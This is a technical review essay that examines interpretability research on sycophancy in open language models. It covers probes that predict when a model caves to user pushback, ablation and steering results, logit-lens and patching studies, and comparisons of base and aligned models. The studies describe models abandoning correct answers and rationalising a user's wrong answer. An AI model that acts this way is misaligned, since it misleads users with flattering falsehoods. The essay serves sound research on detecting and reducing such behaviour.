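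A pilot with Qwen shows why these precautions matter. It contained 52 conversations about 13 questions, and each activation had 1,536 numbers. With so many numbers and so few examples, a difference in means can separate its own training examples under almost any labels. The direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on those examples but only 0.53 on questions left out of the fitting. As the sample grew to 355 conversations, even the score on the training examples fell from 0.79 to 0.62 at the layer the researchers had selected.

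With the full sample, the AUROC was 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama. Qwen's score was just above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.574, and Llama's was below its threshold of 0.581. Both scores were far below 0.70. The same pipeline detected pushback itself with an AUROC of 1.000 in both models.

### Eight models of different sizes

Two months later, Aamir and Bin Adil repeated the experiment on eight models in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026). They used 568 questions and five paraphrases of each kind of pushback. Because each model's direction comes only from questions that produced both a flip and a hold, the samples were still small:

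| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC for capitulation | Shuffled-label threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 |

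The AUROC for detecting pushback was 1.000 in every model, but the signal for capitulation was weak. The AUROC for predicting capitulation was between 0.57 and 0.66 in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and between 0.71 and 0.78 in models with 7 billion or more. These ranges exclude the smallest model, which had too few questions.

The perfect score came on an easy task. In the two models from the first study, the signal was already clearest in layer 1 or 2, where the extra length of a prompt with pushback may be enough to identify it. Success on this task doesn't show that the pipeline would find a faint direction, and the shuffled-label thresholds suggest that most of the small models do contain a faint capitulation direction. This weakens Aamir and Bin Adil's argument that each failure to find a usable capitulation direction is a measured absence because the pipeline found a direction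 known to exist.

Two of the three passing scores are also close to the passing threshold. Aamir and Bin Adil report the score from each model's best layer, and choosing that layer after seeing the scores inflates the result. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that this raised a similar probe's score by about 0.02. Subtracting 0.02 here would put Llama-8B at 0.69, below the threshold, and Qwen-14B right at it.

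Grading errors, on the other hand, lower the measured AUROC. One of the researchers regraded 200 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B and disagreed with the grading model on 38. Based on the published counts, a probe that perfectly predicted the human grades would have an AUROC of about 0.87 against the grading model's labels. If the error rate is similar for larger models, the 0.778 in Qwen-7B is closer to the achievable maximum than it appears.

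The evidence that the signal appears at a particular size comes mainly from Qwen, whose scores were flat up to 3B and then jumped. Llama's scores climbed gradually, but Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning the 8B model and training them to imitate larger ones, so the Llama models aren't independent tests of the effect of size.

### What removing the direction can establish

Aamir and Bin Adil removed the capitulation direction from the residual stream at every layer of three models, then tested them on questions they hadn't used to fit it. A negative change means fewer flips:

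| Model | Flips before ablation | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

The ablation removed about a quarter of the flips in Qwen-7B and had no detectable effect in Qwen-1.5B or Llama-8B. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the further a direction exceeds the 0.70 threshold, the more likely it is to affect behaviour. Three models are weak evidence for this, and the interval for Qwen-1.5B includes a reduction as large as the one in Qwen-7B. The interval for Llama-8B excludes an effect of that size, but about 13% of that model's replies degenerated into repetition with or without the ablation.

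Removing a random direction from Qwen-7B as a control would also strengthen that model's result. The negative control is instead the direction from Qwen-1.5B, but a different model may react differently to any disturbance.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that removing one direction from a model's activations can't show whether the model needs the information that a probe found there. Suppose the activations store the same yes-or-no fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Removing the direction that the probe reads leaves (0, y), so the original probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second number. The model's performance collapses if later layers use the first number and doesn't change if they use the second, even though the information survives in both cases.

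Jiang tested this on small models trained to keep track of a property of their input, such as whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe, and its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then kept removing directions and refitting until no linear probe beat guessing or 100 directions had been removed.

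On the odd-or-even task and another that tracks a sequence of permutations, the models relied mostly on representations that had looked irrelevant. Removing one direction had reduced their performance by at most 4.9%, but removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten comparisons. Removing equally many random directions eliminated less than 4%.

These models are much simpler than a chat assistant, but the same reasoning applies to capitulation. Despite the null result, Llama-8B may still use information about whether it will give in, because that information may survive in other directions. The reduction in Qwen-7B suggests that its behaviour is sensitive to the direction, but not that capitulation requires the information the probe read. Unlike single-layer ablation, removing the direction at every layer stops later layers from writing it back,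 but it leaves any copies of the information in other directions intact.

An easy check would be to fit a new probe to the ablated activations and see whether it still predicts flips. If it does, researchers could remove more directions until a new probe fails, then compare the effect on flips with that of removing the same number of random directions. But Qwen-7B has only 75 usable questions, so it would be hard to tell real directions from overfitted ones.

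### The objection as a giveaway

Comparing flips and holds on the same question controls for the question but not for the kind of pushback. Each question appears only once with each kind of pushback, so the flip and the hold followed different kinds in all 1,499 matched pairs that Aamir and Bin Adil counted across the eight models.

Some objections work better than others. On 64 questions, Qwen-7B flipped in response to either plain doubt or an emotional appeal, but not both. Plain doubt caused the flip on 49 of them. A probe that detected only which objection the user had made could therefore rank the flip above the hold on 77% of those questions, without any information about the model's response.

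The same calculation for the other models gives an uncomfortable pattern:

| Model | AUROC for capitulation | Flips identified from the objection alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 49 of 64 (77%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | 33 of 43 (77%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 45 of 64 (70%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.655 | 51 of 80 (64%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 37 of 52 (71%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | 35 of 63 (56%) |
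| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.569 | 35 of 65 (54%) |

Apart from Qwen-1.5B, the probe does better in models where the kind of objection matters more. Larger models may respond more consistently to one kind of objection, which may partly explain why a capitulation direction appears to emerge with size. The comparison covers only two of the four kinds of objection and seven models, so it can't show how much of the AUROC comes from this consistency.

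The attention heads in layer 0, the first layer, provide more direct evidence. They have combined information from the words in the prompt only once, so they can hardly encode whether the model is about to give in. Yet in Qwen-7B, 57% of them exceeded their own shuffled-label thresholds at separating flips from holds, compared with 25% of the heads in the middle third of the layers. In both Qwen-14B and Llama-8B, about 22% of the layer 0 heads did so. These heads are probably detecting the wording of the objection, which conveys how the user disagrees. If so, part of the capitulation score is a stance signal.

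Aamir and Bin Adil noticed that the main direction might mostly identify the kind of pushback, so they added a check. For each kind of pushback, they took the average activation across all questions when the model flipped its answer and subtracted the average when it held. They expected the resulting directions to have little in common if the main direction mostly identified the kind of pushback. All 46 cosine similarities between them were positive, ranging from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen-7B.

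This is only mildly reassuring. Each direction is computed by comparing different questions, so the directions could be similar because they all detect questions on which the model tends to flip. Meaningless labels can also produce positive similarities. Lee measured a similarity of 0.785 between a direction for abandoning right answers and one for correcting wrong answers, but withdrew the measurement after shuffled labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9. The check by Aamir and Bin Adil needs the same comparison with shuffled labels.

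### Using the same objection every time

Lee's own experiment avoids the wording problem. Four open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user always replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee's main probe read the activations just before the model's first answer, so it couldn't have detected the user's later objection.

An obvious predictor at that point is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. In Qwen3-4B, when the later reply was allowed up to 1,024 tokens, confidence alone predicted capitulation with an AUROC of 0.797, and adding the probe raised this to 0.841. The gain was between 0.04 and 0.06 in three of four runs, but the fourth, which had only 58 capitulations, showed none. The probe alone never predicted capitulation significantly better than confidence did.

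So the model's uncertainty about the answer accounts for much of what can be predicted before the objection. It doesn't account for everything, because Qwen3-4B also abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. But the probe's extra contribution could come from the question's subject or difficulty, since each question appears only once. Lee uses the same objection for different questions, while Aamir and Bin Adil vary the objection to the same question.

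Lee also tested whether probes detect a tendency to give in or a more general tendency to change answers. This time the probe read the activations at the end of the objection. Lee fitted it to separate corrected answers from unchanged ones, using only questions the model had first answered wrongly. Lee then applied it to questions the model had first answered correctly.

When Lee cut replies off after 96 tokens (256 for one model), the probe predicted capitulation with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model and layer, and added information beyond confidence. When replies could run to 1,024 tokens, it added nothing beyond confidence. The activations at the end of the objection were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from what the models wrote afterwards.

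So when replies are short, a capitulation probe may partly detect a readiness to change any answer. Aamir and Bin Adil asked for concise answers and capped replies at 150 tokens, so their probes may do the same. Such a direction is a poor target for steering. When Lee steered Qwen3-4B to keep its answers, without letting it reason, capitulation fell from 6.1% to zero, but corrections of wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

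### Why the findings disagree

Both groups studied Llama-3.2-3B, so model size can't explain the difference in their results. Genadi and colleagues halved its rate of abandoned answers by steering selected heads. Aamir and Bin Adil scanned all 672 of its heads at the end of the prompt and found none that passed their shuffled-label test. The best head had an AUROC of 0.650, slightly below the 0.655 needed to exceed the shuffled-label runs. Heads did pass this test in the three largest models, but those models also had the strongest signals in their residual streams, so at this position the heads didn't contain a signal that was missing from the residual stream.

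The most likely explanation for the different probe scores is that only one group's probes read the reply. The experiments also used different questions and objections, and only Aamir and Bin Adil compared outcomes on the same question. They acknowledge that their data can't settle the disagreement.

The steering results don't conflict with the weak forecasts, because steering acts while the model writes and may affect a process that has barely begun at the end of the prompt. Steering Llama's heads also seems to have been more selective than Lee's steering. If the test set did contain 164 questions, Llama corrected 20 of its wrong answers without steering and 18 with it, while the number of correct answers it abandoned fell by more than half.

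In three open models, Chen and colleagues found that an objection like "Are you sure?" acts through different attention heads from those that carry a user's stated opinion. The heads involved in the objection suppress the model's original answer and promote another. When the objection names an alternative answer, the models largely reuse the heads for stated opinions. A probe fitted on users who state a belief could therefore miss cases where the model gives in to a user who only expresses doubt.

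It is still unclear how much of the 99.6% accuracy would remain if Genadi and colleagues' probes were fitted at the end of the prompt. The probes could be refitted there and at each token of the reply, then compared with a classifier that reads only the text so far. If accuracy jumped for both at the first words of an apology, the probes would be recognising a capitulation already under way.

It is equally unclear how much of the 0.71 to 0.78 in the larger models would remain after controlling for the objection. Researchers could control for it by subtracting from each activation the average for its question and the average for its exact objection, with both averages calculated from conversations not used for testing. A probe that still predicted flips would be detecting that a particular objection is likely to work on a particular question, which can't be determined from either one alone.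 Repeating one question with one objection wouldn't provide this control, because the activations would be identical every time.

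## Where a stated belief turns into a deferring answer

For a model to defer, attention has to carry the user's claim to the position where the model forms its answer, and the claim then has to override the answer the model would otherwise give. A deference signal, if there is one, should appear after the point where a probe of the activations finds only the claim and before the point where it finds only the answer.

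### The favoured answer, layer by layer

*When Truth Is Overridden* tested seven models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. The plain prompt contained only the question. The opinion prompt began with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a randomly chosen wrong answer. The models picked the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. This rate overstates deference, because a model that guessed among the four options would agree with the user 25% of the time.

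To see when the user's answer took the lead, the researchers used the *logit lens*. A model ends its computation by turning its final activations into a logit for each possible next word. The logit lens applies this last step to the activations of an earlier layer, to show which answer the model would choose if it stopped there. The researchers then rescaled the logits of the four options so that the leading option scores 1 and the last scores 0:

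$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - \min(l)}{\max(l) - \min(l)}$$

If the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 6, 4 and 1, then B scores 1 and C scores (4 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.6.

In the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer stood out. The two prompts diverged between layers 16 and 19, where the correct answer grew stronger with the plain prompt and the user's answer grew stronger with the opinion prompt. Despite the paper's title, the correct answer never had a strong lead for the opinion to override.

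In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave the same model medical exam questions with a hint that a physician favoured a wrong answer. They found the switch at layer 17. Vennemeyer and colleagues found directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement that also separate in the middle layers.

The opinion may start to have an effect earlier than this. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the logit lens can be unreliable because earlier layers often store information in a different form from the last layer. They use a *tuned lens*, which learns a correction for each layer.

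A linear probe needs more than the answer the model favors to detect deference. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and we code both the user's stance and the model's leaning as −1 for A and +1 for B. Roughly, the model is deferring when the two numbers match. The deferring cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the resisting cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference-in-means direction is zero, and no other weighted sum of the two numbers separates the groups. A linear probe can detect deference here only if the model has also computed whether the numbers match.

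This may explain a result from Joswin and colleagues. For each question where the physician's hint had changed the answer, they subtracted the activation without the hint from the activation with it, at the layer where the hinted answer takes over. Adding this difference to the run without the hint changed between 63% and 82% of answers to the hinted one. Adding the average difference across questions changed at most 7%, no more than a random vector did. They conclude that the signal is specific to each question. A simpler explanation is that the hints named different letters, so the pushes toward A, B, C and D largely cancelled out in the average.

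Joswin and colleagues also argue that the hint erases the correct answer from the activations. They fitted probes to detect the correct answer on plain prompts, then applied them to prompts with the hint. On questions where Gemma-2-9B gave in to the hint, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. But when a model answers a plain question correctly, the correct answer is also the one it is about to give, so the probes may have learned to detect the model's upcoming answer instead. Jayabahu's probes failed in the same way, and refitting them recovered the truth. Refitting the probes on prompts with hints might recover the correct answer here too.

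*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) offers evidence that a model's internal signal of an error survives pressure from a user to agree. In twelve open models, the same few attention heads signalled that a statement was wrong, both when the model judged it in isolation and when a user pressed the model to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model resist pressure. But if they also signal the error when the model gives in, detecting that signal won't be enough to predict whether the model will defer.

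### Patching the last layer

The logit lens only observes activations, so *When Truth Is Overridden* also copied them between the plain and opinion runs. It did this at the layer where the two runs differed most, which was layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen2.5-7B. Copying Llama's plain activations into the opinion run cut its agreement with the user by 36 percentage points. Copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47%.

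This is weaker evidence than it seems. Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, and patching the last one replaces the activations from which the model directly computes its answer, so the answer should change almost by construction.

The numbers fit this explanation. Llama normally agrees with mistaken users about 47% of the time, and a 36-point drop leaves 11%. That is how often it would pick the user's answer by chance if it got two thirds of the plain questions right and spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options. Patching each layer from 10 to 20 would better show where the user's opinion begins to control the answer.

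### Claimed expertise

In a third set of prompts, users described themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts before stating a wrong opinion. A beginner might be a novice in high-school statistics, and an expert an authority in computational linguistics. The paper concludes that opinions cause sycophancy and that claimed expertise barely matters. It reports differences of at most 4.4 points in any model, but its appendix shows a 7-point difference for Pythia.

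Attributing the opinion to someone else ("they believe") lowered agreement by 13.6 points on average. The extended version of *When Truth Is Overridden* gives the agreement rates by level:

| Model | "I believe": beginner | "I believe": expert | "They believe": beginner | "They believe": expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
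| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

When users described themselves, only Pythia agreed more with experts. When the prompt described someone else, all four models with assistant training agreed more with experts, by 6 to 11 points. The other three models showed no consistent pattern.

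The paper's explanation is that models do not encode the user's expertise. As evidence, it reports that the average activations for the three expertise levels pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997, while the average for users who gave only an opinion pointed almost the opposite way. These similarities fit together exactly as angles in a plane would, so the researchers seem to have reduced each activation to two numbers before comparing them. Those numbers would mostly reflect whether the user gives a self-description at all, which is the largest difference between the prompts, and could easily miss a smaller difference between novices and experts.

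A better test would be to fit a linear probe for expertise and try it on job titles that weren't in its training data. If the probe worked, claimed expertise would be another case of a model encoding something about the user without acting on it. The third-person results make this plausible, since a model can't respond to expertise without encoding it in some form. But the experiment doesn't show that the model encodes expertise without using it when users describe themselves.

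In other experiments, expertise mattered a great deal. Joswin and colleagues attributed the same wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. Attributing it to the physician lowered accuracy from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B, while attributing it to the first-year student had almost no effect.

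Joswin and colleagues suggest that their result differs because they used recognised titles, matched the expert's field to the question and attributed the opinion to a third party. In the earlier study, a self-described expert could be giving an opinion outside their field.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned correct answers 84% of the time when "a Stanford professor" suggested another answer, and 38% of the time when the user did. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned them about 51% of the time in both cases. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* (2026) reports that a sophisticated tone causes more deference than explicit expertise in some models.

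The medical prompts would make a useful test for probes. The physician and the first-year student favour the same answer, so a probe for that answer should give both prompts similar scores, while a deference probe should score the physician's prompt much higher. The test would need several titles for each level of authority.

### One weight matrix

After attention has brought in the user's claim, a feed-forward block (also called an MLP) transforms the result. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* traces sycophancy to a single weight matrix in one of these blocks in ten of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

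The method relies on a standard way of splitting a matrix into simpler parts, called singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each part takes the component of the incoming activations along a direction v, multiplies it by a strength σ, and outputs the result along another direction u. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. Compressing the dominant part means reducing its strength and leaving the others unchanged. For example, a matrix with strengths 10 and 1 might turn the input (1, 1) into (10, 1). Halving the larger strength changes the output to (5, 1).

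Compression reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points in the ten models, and stronger compression reduced it more. Amplifying the same part raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral inputs. In the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, many parts of the matrix contributed to compliance, and the edit failed. Noël had predicted the failure from the weights before testing the model's behaviour.

The dominant part has the largest effect on the matrix's output, so changing it may affect much more than deference. Noël reports in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* that strong compression can harm other abilities, although a suitable edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning in Gemma-4-E2B. If the sycophancy test offered two options, a model reduced to guessing would still agree half the time, so damage alone could explain a fall in agreement from 81% to 50%, but not a fall of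 77 points.

The matrix's weights are the same for every prompt, so they can't by themselves signal when the model is deferring. A researcher could build a probe by measuring how far each prompt's activations point along v₁ and testing whether this predicts deference. If every mistaken user produced a high score, whether or not the model deferred, the score would be only a stance signal, even though the matrix might be essential for deference. Similarly, the attention heads that Genadi and colleagues found attending to a user's doubt may be active whether or not the model gives in.

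### Sentences that commit a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and each sentence becomes input for the rest of the reply. Deference can therefore develop long after the model has read the prompt. *Sycophantic Anchors* looks for the sentences where deference develops in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers used school science questions that each model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. They put each question at the end of a conversation in which the user described a personal connection to the topic, then suggested a wrong answer. In one conversation, the user's grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami, and the user suggested that plate boundaries cause tidal waves and sedimentation. The correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes.

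To measure a sentence's effect, the researchers cut off the reasoning just before it and had the model complete the reply 20 times. They did the same from just after the sentence. The sentence's importance is the drop in accuracy:

$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = \text{acc}(s_1 \ldots s_{k-1}) - \text{acc}(s_1 \ldots s_k)$$

If 16 of 20 completions are correct before a sentence and 4 of 20 after it, the sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A *sycophantic anchor* is a sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 in a reply that ends with the user's wrong answer. In the tsunami example, the anchor was the fifth sentence, where the model mentioned the village and leaned toward the user's answer. A sentence that raises accuracy by at least 0.5 is a *correct reasoning anchor*.

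Resampling shows that a sentence changed the outcome, but not that the user's opinion caused the sentence. An ordinary mistake that happened to lead to the user's answer would produce the same result. Running the same test without the user's opinion would help distinguish such mistakes from deference.

The number of anchors also looks too high. The importances in a reply add up to its accuracy at the start minus its accuracy at the end, so their sum can't exceed 1. A reply can have more than two sycophantic anchors only if accuracy recovers between them. The researchers counted 1,462 anchors in the distilled Llama model's replies, but the model gave in to the user in only 101 replies. That is more than 14 anchors per sycophantic reply, and the average reply had only about 20 sentences. The labels may not have followed the stated definition.

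The researchers fitted linear probes at the end of the prompt and at the end of each anchor. They also predicted how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over the user's, measured by the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. The table gives R², the share of the variation in this ratio that a linear model or a small neural network could predict:

| Model | Accuracy at end of prompt | Accuracy at anchor | Linear R² | Network R² |
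|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Accuracy was 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt, compared with 50% for guessing, and rose by 8 to 18 points by the anchor. The paper takes this as proof that the prompt doesn't determine sycophancy. It is plausible that the prompt doesn't fully determine it, but 68% is well above guessing, so the prompt seems to contain some information about the outcome.

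The low scores may also be partly an artefact. All the sentences in a reply share the same prompt, so the activations at the end of the prompt are identical for each of them. If the probe had to distinguish anchors from ordinary sentences in the same replies, it couldn't have done so from those activations. The paper doesn't make clear which sentences this probe compared.

The neural network's advantage over the linear model makes sense if the signal depends on a comparison between two answers. The correct answer and the one the user suggested vary from question to question, so no single direction can represent that comparison. The ratio also reflects how difficult the question is. The researchers could remove this effect by subtracting the ratio for the same question asked without the user's suggestion.

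By the end of an anchor, the sentence's words are already in the text, so the researchers compared their probes with a classifier that used only word frequencies. This time they included sentences with an importance of at least 0.2 in either direction. The preprint *Sycophantic Anchors* reports that in the Llama model the probe scored 91.9% and the classifier 76.7%. The two scored about the same in the Qwen models, and in Falcon the classifier scored higher, at 75.9% to the probe's 67.2%.

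The researchers suggest that Falcon, which combines attention with Mamba, another architecture, stores the signal in components they didn't probe. This is hard to assess because the paper names layer 34 as Falcon's best for probing but elsewhere reports that probes there scored exactly 50%. Even the Llama result doesn't rule out that the probe is detecting features of the text itself, because the word-frequency control ignores word order. A language model given the same text would be a stronger control.

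### When the outcome can be predicted

Feng and colleagues tracked how strongly three open models preferred the user's answer as they reasoned. A preference for it was often visible at the first token of the reply, but it could grow or disappear as the model wrote. Sometimes a model began by favouring its own answer and ended with the user's. The researchers sorted replies by their final answers, so some movement toward those answers was inevitable, but the starting points show that the initial preference was often misleading.

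A probe at the end of the prompt can therefore give false alarms as well as miss deference. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without an opinion, it switched to the user's answer about 38% of the time when it answered directly and 8% when it reasoned first. A probe that perfectly predicted the direct answers would flag 38 of every 100 questions, and at least 30 of those alarms would be false if the model reasoned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went the other way, from 8% to 17%, so an equivalent probe would miss at least half of its deferring answers. (These calculations assume the same set of questions in both conditions.)

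Other research has found stronger signals before the reasoning begins. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) fitted probes at that point to predict whether a model would justify an answer suggested by a hint. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), these probes matched or beat monitors that read the full reasoning. The same paper reports that probes at the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks.

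Predicting an answer is easier than predicting deference, since a model's knowledge is often enough to determine its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for example, used a difference-in-means probe to distinguish a final "yes" from a final "no". But predicting whether a model will justify a hinted answer is close to predicting deference, so deference may not always form during the reasoning.

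Probes that read activations during the reasoning can confuse a signal of the final answer with a signal of what the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) draws this distinction. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, the probes improved fastest over the last five tokens of the anchor, which could mean that the model was committing to an answer or only that it was finishing a sentence in favour of the user's answer.

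Resampling could help determine when deference forms. Researchers could record a probe's prediction at the end of the prompt and after each sentence the model writes, and generate 20 new completions from each point. If about half of the completions defer, the outcome is still open. If nearly all of them defer and the probe's score is low, the probe has failed to detect that the model is already set to defer.

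## Comparing base models with their aligned versions

A base model and its aligned version can process the same prompt, so only the weights differ. If the aligned model defers and the base model doesn't, a probe that gives both the same score is detecting the user's stance. Information found only in the aligned model's activations may be a deference signal, but assistant training also changes many other things, including how a model represents what users say. The comparison also depends on the base model being less deferential, which researchers dispute.

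### Borrowing the aligned model's labels

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared base and aligned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of misleading cue. The cue closest to a stated belief is a suggested wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is C". Other cues include an irrelevant fact about a wrong option and a fake earlier reply in which the assistant chose a wrong answer.

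Each model answered every question with a single letter, once with the cue and once without it. A prompt counted as flipped if the model was right without the cue and gave the cued letter with it. It counted as resisted if the model was right both times. The researchers used three datasets to compute a difference-in-means direction between flipped and resisted prompts at the last prompt token, then tested the direction on a fourth dataset.

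A base model that never flips has no flips to average, so Gupta and colleagues borrowed labels from the aligned model:

1. Run the aligned model on every prompt and label each prompt as flipped or resisted.
2. Run the base model on the same prompts and record its activations.
3. Fit a direction to the base activations using the aligned model's labels, and measure its AUROC on the held-out dataset.
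4. Delete the cue from every prompt, keep the labels, and repeat the fitting and testing.
5. Subtract the AUROC without the cue from the AUROC with it.

The subtraction controls for question difficulty and should leave the part of the prediction that depends on the cue.

In four of the five families, the base model almost never flipped:

| Model | Base: flipped | Base: resisted | Aligned: flipped | Aligned: resisted |
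|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 3,162 | 5,953 | 6,733 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 3,925 | 5,222 | 11,236 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 1,342 | 5,626 | 5,664 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 3,427 | 7,146 | 3,900 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | 4,668 | 3,677 | 11,906 |

These counts cover all seven cues. With suggested answers alone, the Llama base model flipped twice and resisted 410 times, while the aligned model flipped 896 times and resisted 1,752 times.

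In the aligned models, the direction for suggested answers predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88, averaging 0.83 in the four families whose base models rarely flipped. Directions fitted to those base models' activations averaged 0.70 with the suggestion and 0.54 without it. For the five other cues that could be tested on a held-out dataset, the base models averaged 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. So only an explicit suggestion clearly raised the AUROC in the base models.

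Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning strengthens the signal three- to fivefold. This overstates the difference for suggested answers, because they subtracted the score without the cue from the base models' results but only a random direction's score from the aligned models'. When both are measured from 0.5, the signal is 0.33 in the aligned models and 0.20 in the base models.

The questions themselves may also account for some of the aligned models' 0.83. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a later paper by three of the same researchers, models' confidence before seeing the cue predicted flips with an average AUROC of 0.69. But a difference-in-means direction for confidence reached only 0.53, so confidence probably doesn't explain most of what the flip direction detects.

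Steering provides some evidence that the direction affects answers. Gupta and colleagues subtracted it at every layer, at a strength that kept at least 90% of the resisted answers correct. This restored the correct answer on only 7% of flipped prompts in Llama and up to 20% in Qwen, compared with less than 5% for a random direction.

The experiment excluded prompts where the cue pointed to the right answer, so it can't show whether steering also makes a model ignore good suggestions. *Many Biases, One Circuit* found this problem with a different intervention. Cutting Gemma-2-2B's attention to a suggestion to a tenth of its normal weight removed 75% of the wrong answers that bad suggestions had added and 76% of the accuracy that good ones had added.

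### What the base signal could be

An AUROC of 0.70 is surprisingly high for models that almost never flip. Every prompt contains a user's opinion, so the probe must be detecting more than its presence. The suggestions differ in the letter they name and in their wording. If the aligned model follows confident suggestions more often than tentative ones, a base probe that detects the wording will predict some of its flips. Deleting the suggestion also deletes its wording, so the control can't subtract this effect. Gupta and colleagues checked that their directions weren't mainly detecting the answer letter, but only in the aligned models.

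The probe might also be detecting how plausible the suggested answer is, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. The control doesn't remove this effect either, because a prompt without the suggestion doesn't contain any information about which option the user would have named.

The fake earlier reply is some evidence against this explanation. It also names a wrong option, but the base models' AUROC was 0.51 with it and 0.53 without it. If base activations encoded the plausibility of any option named in the prompt, this cue should have produced a signal too. However, the base models may have been unable to interpret a reply attributed to an assistant.

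A third possibility is latent deference, in which the base model shifts toward the user's answer, but not enough to change its own. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* provides some support for this. It measures the push, which is how much a suggestion narrows the lead of the model's own answer, and so can detect deference even when the answer stays the same. Suggestions pushed every base model tested toward the option they named.

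Much of that push came from just mentioning the option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. In base models, the user's own opinion added only about one logit to the effect of a bare mention.

A prompt that only mentions B would therefore be a better control for the base probe than one with the cue deleted. If the AUROC stayed near 0.70, the probe would be detecting the letter or the option's plausibility. If it fell toward 0.54, wording or latent deference would be more likely explanations.

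Researchers could also fit the probe to how far the cue shifts the base model's own answer on each prompt, which wouldn't require labels from the aligned model. With the aligned model's labels, the cues didn't help the Qwen base model's activations predict flips, even though the base model flipped more often than its aligned version. On average, the AUROC was 0.03 lower with the cue than without it. If the two versions defer on different questions, even a good deference signal in the base model would fail this test. The protocol can therefore show whether a base model's activations predict the aligned model's flips, but not whether the base model has a deference signal of its own.

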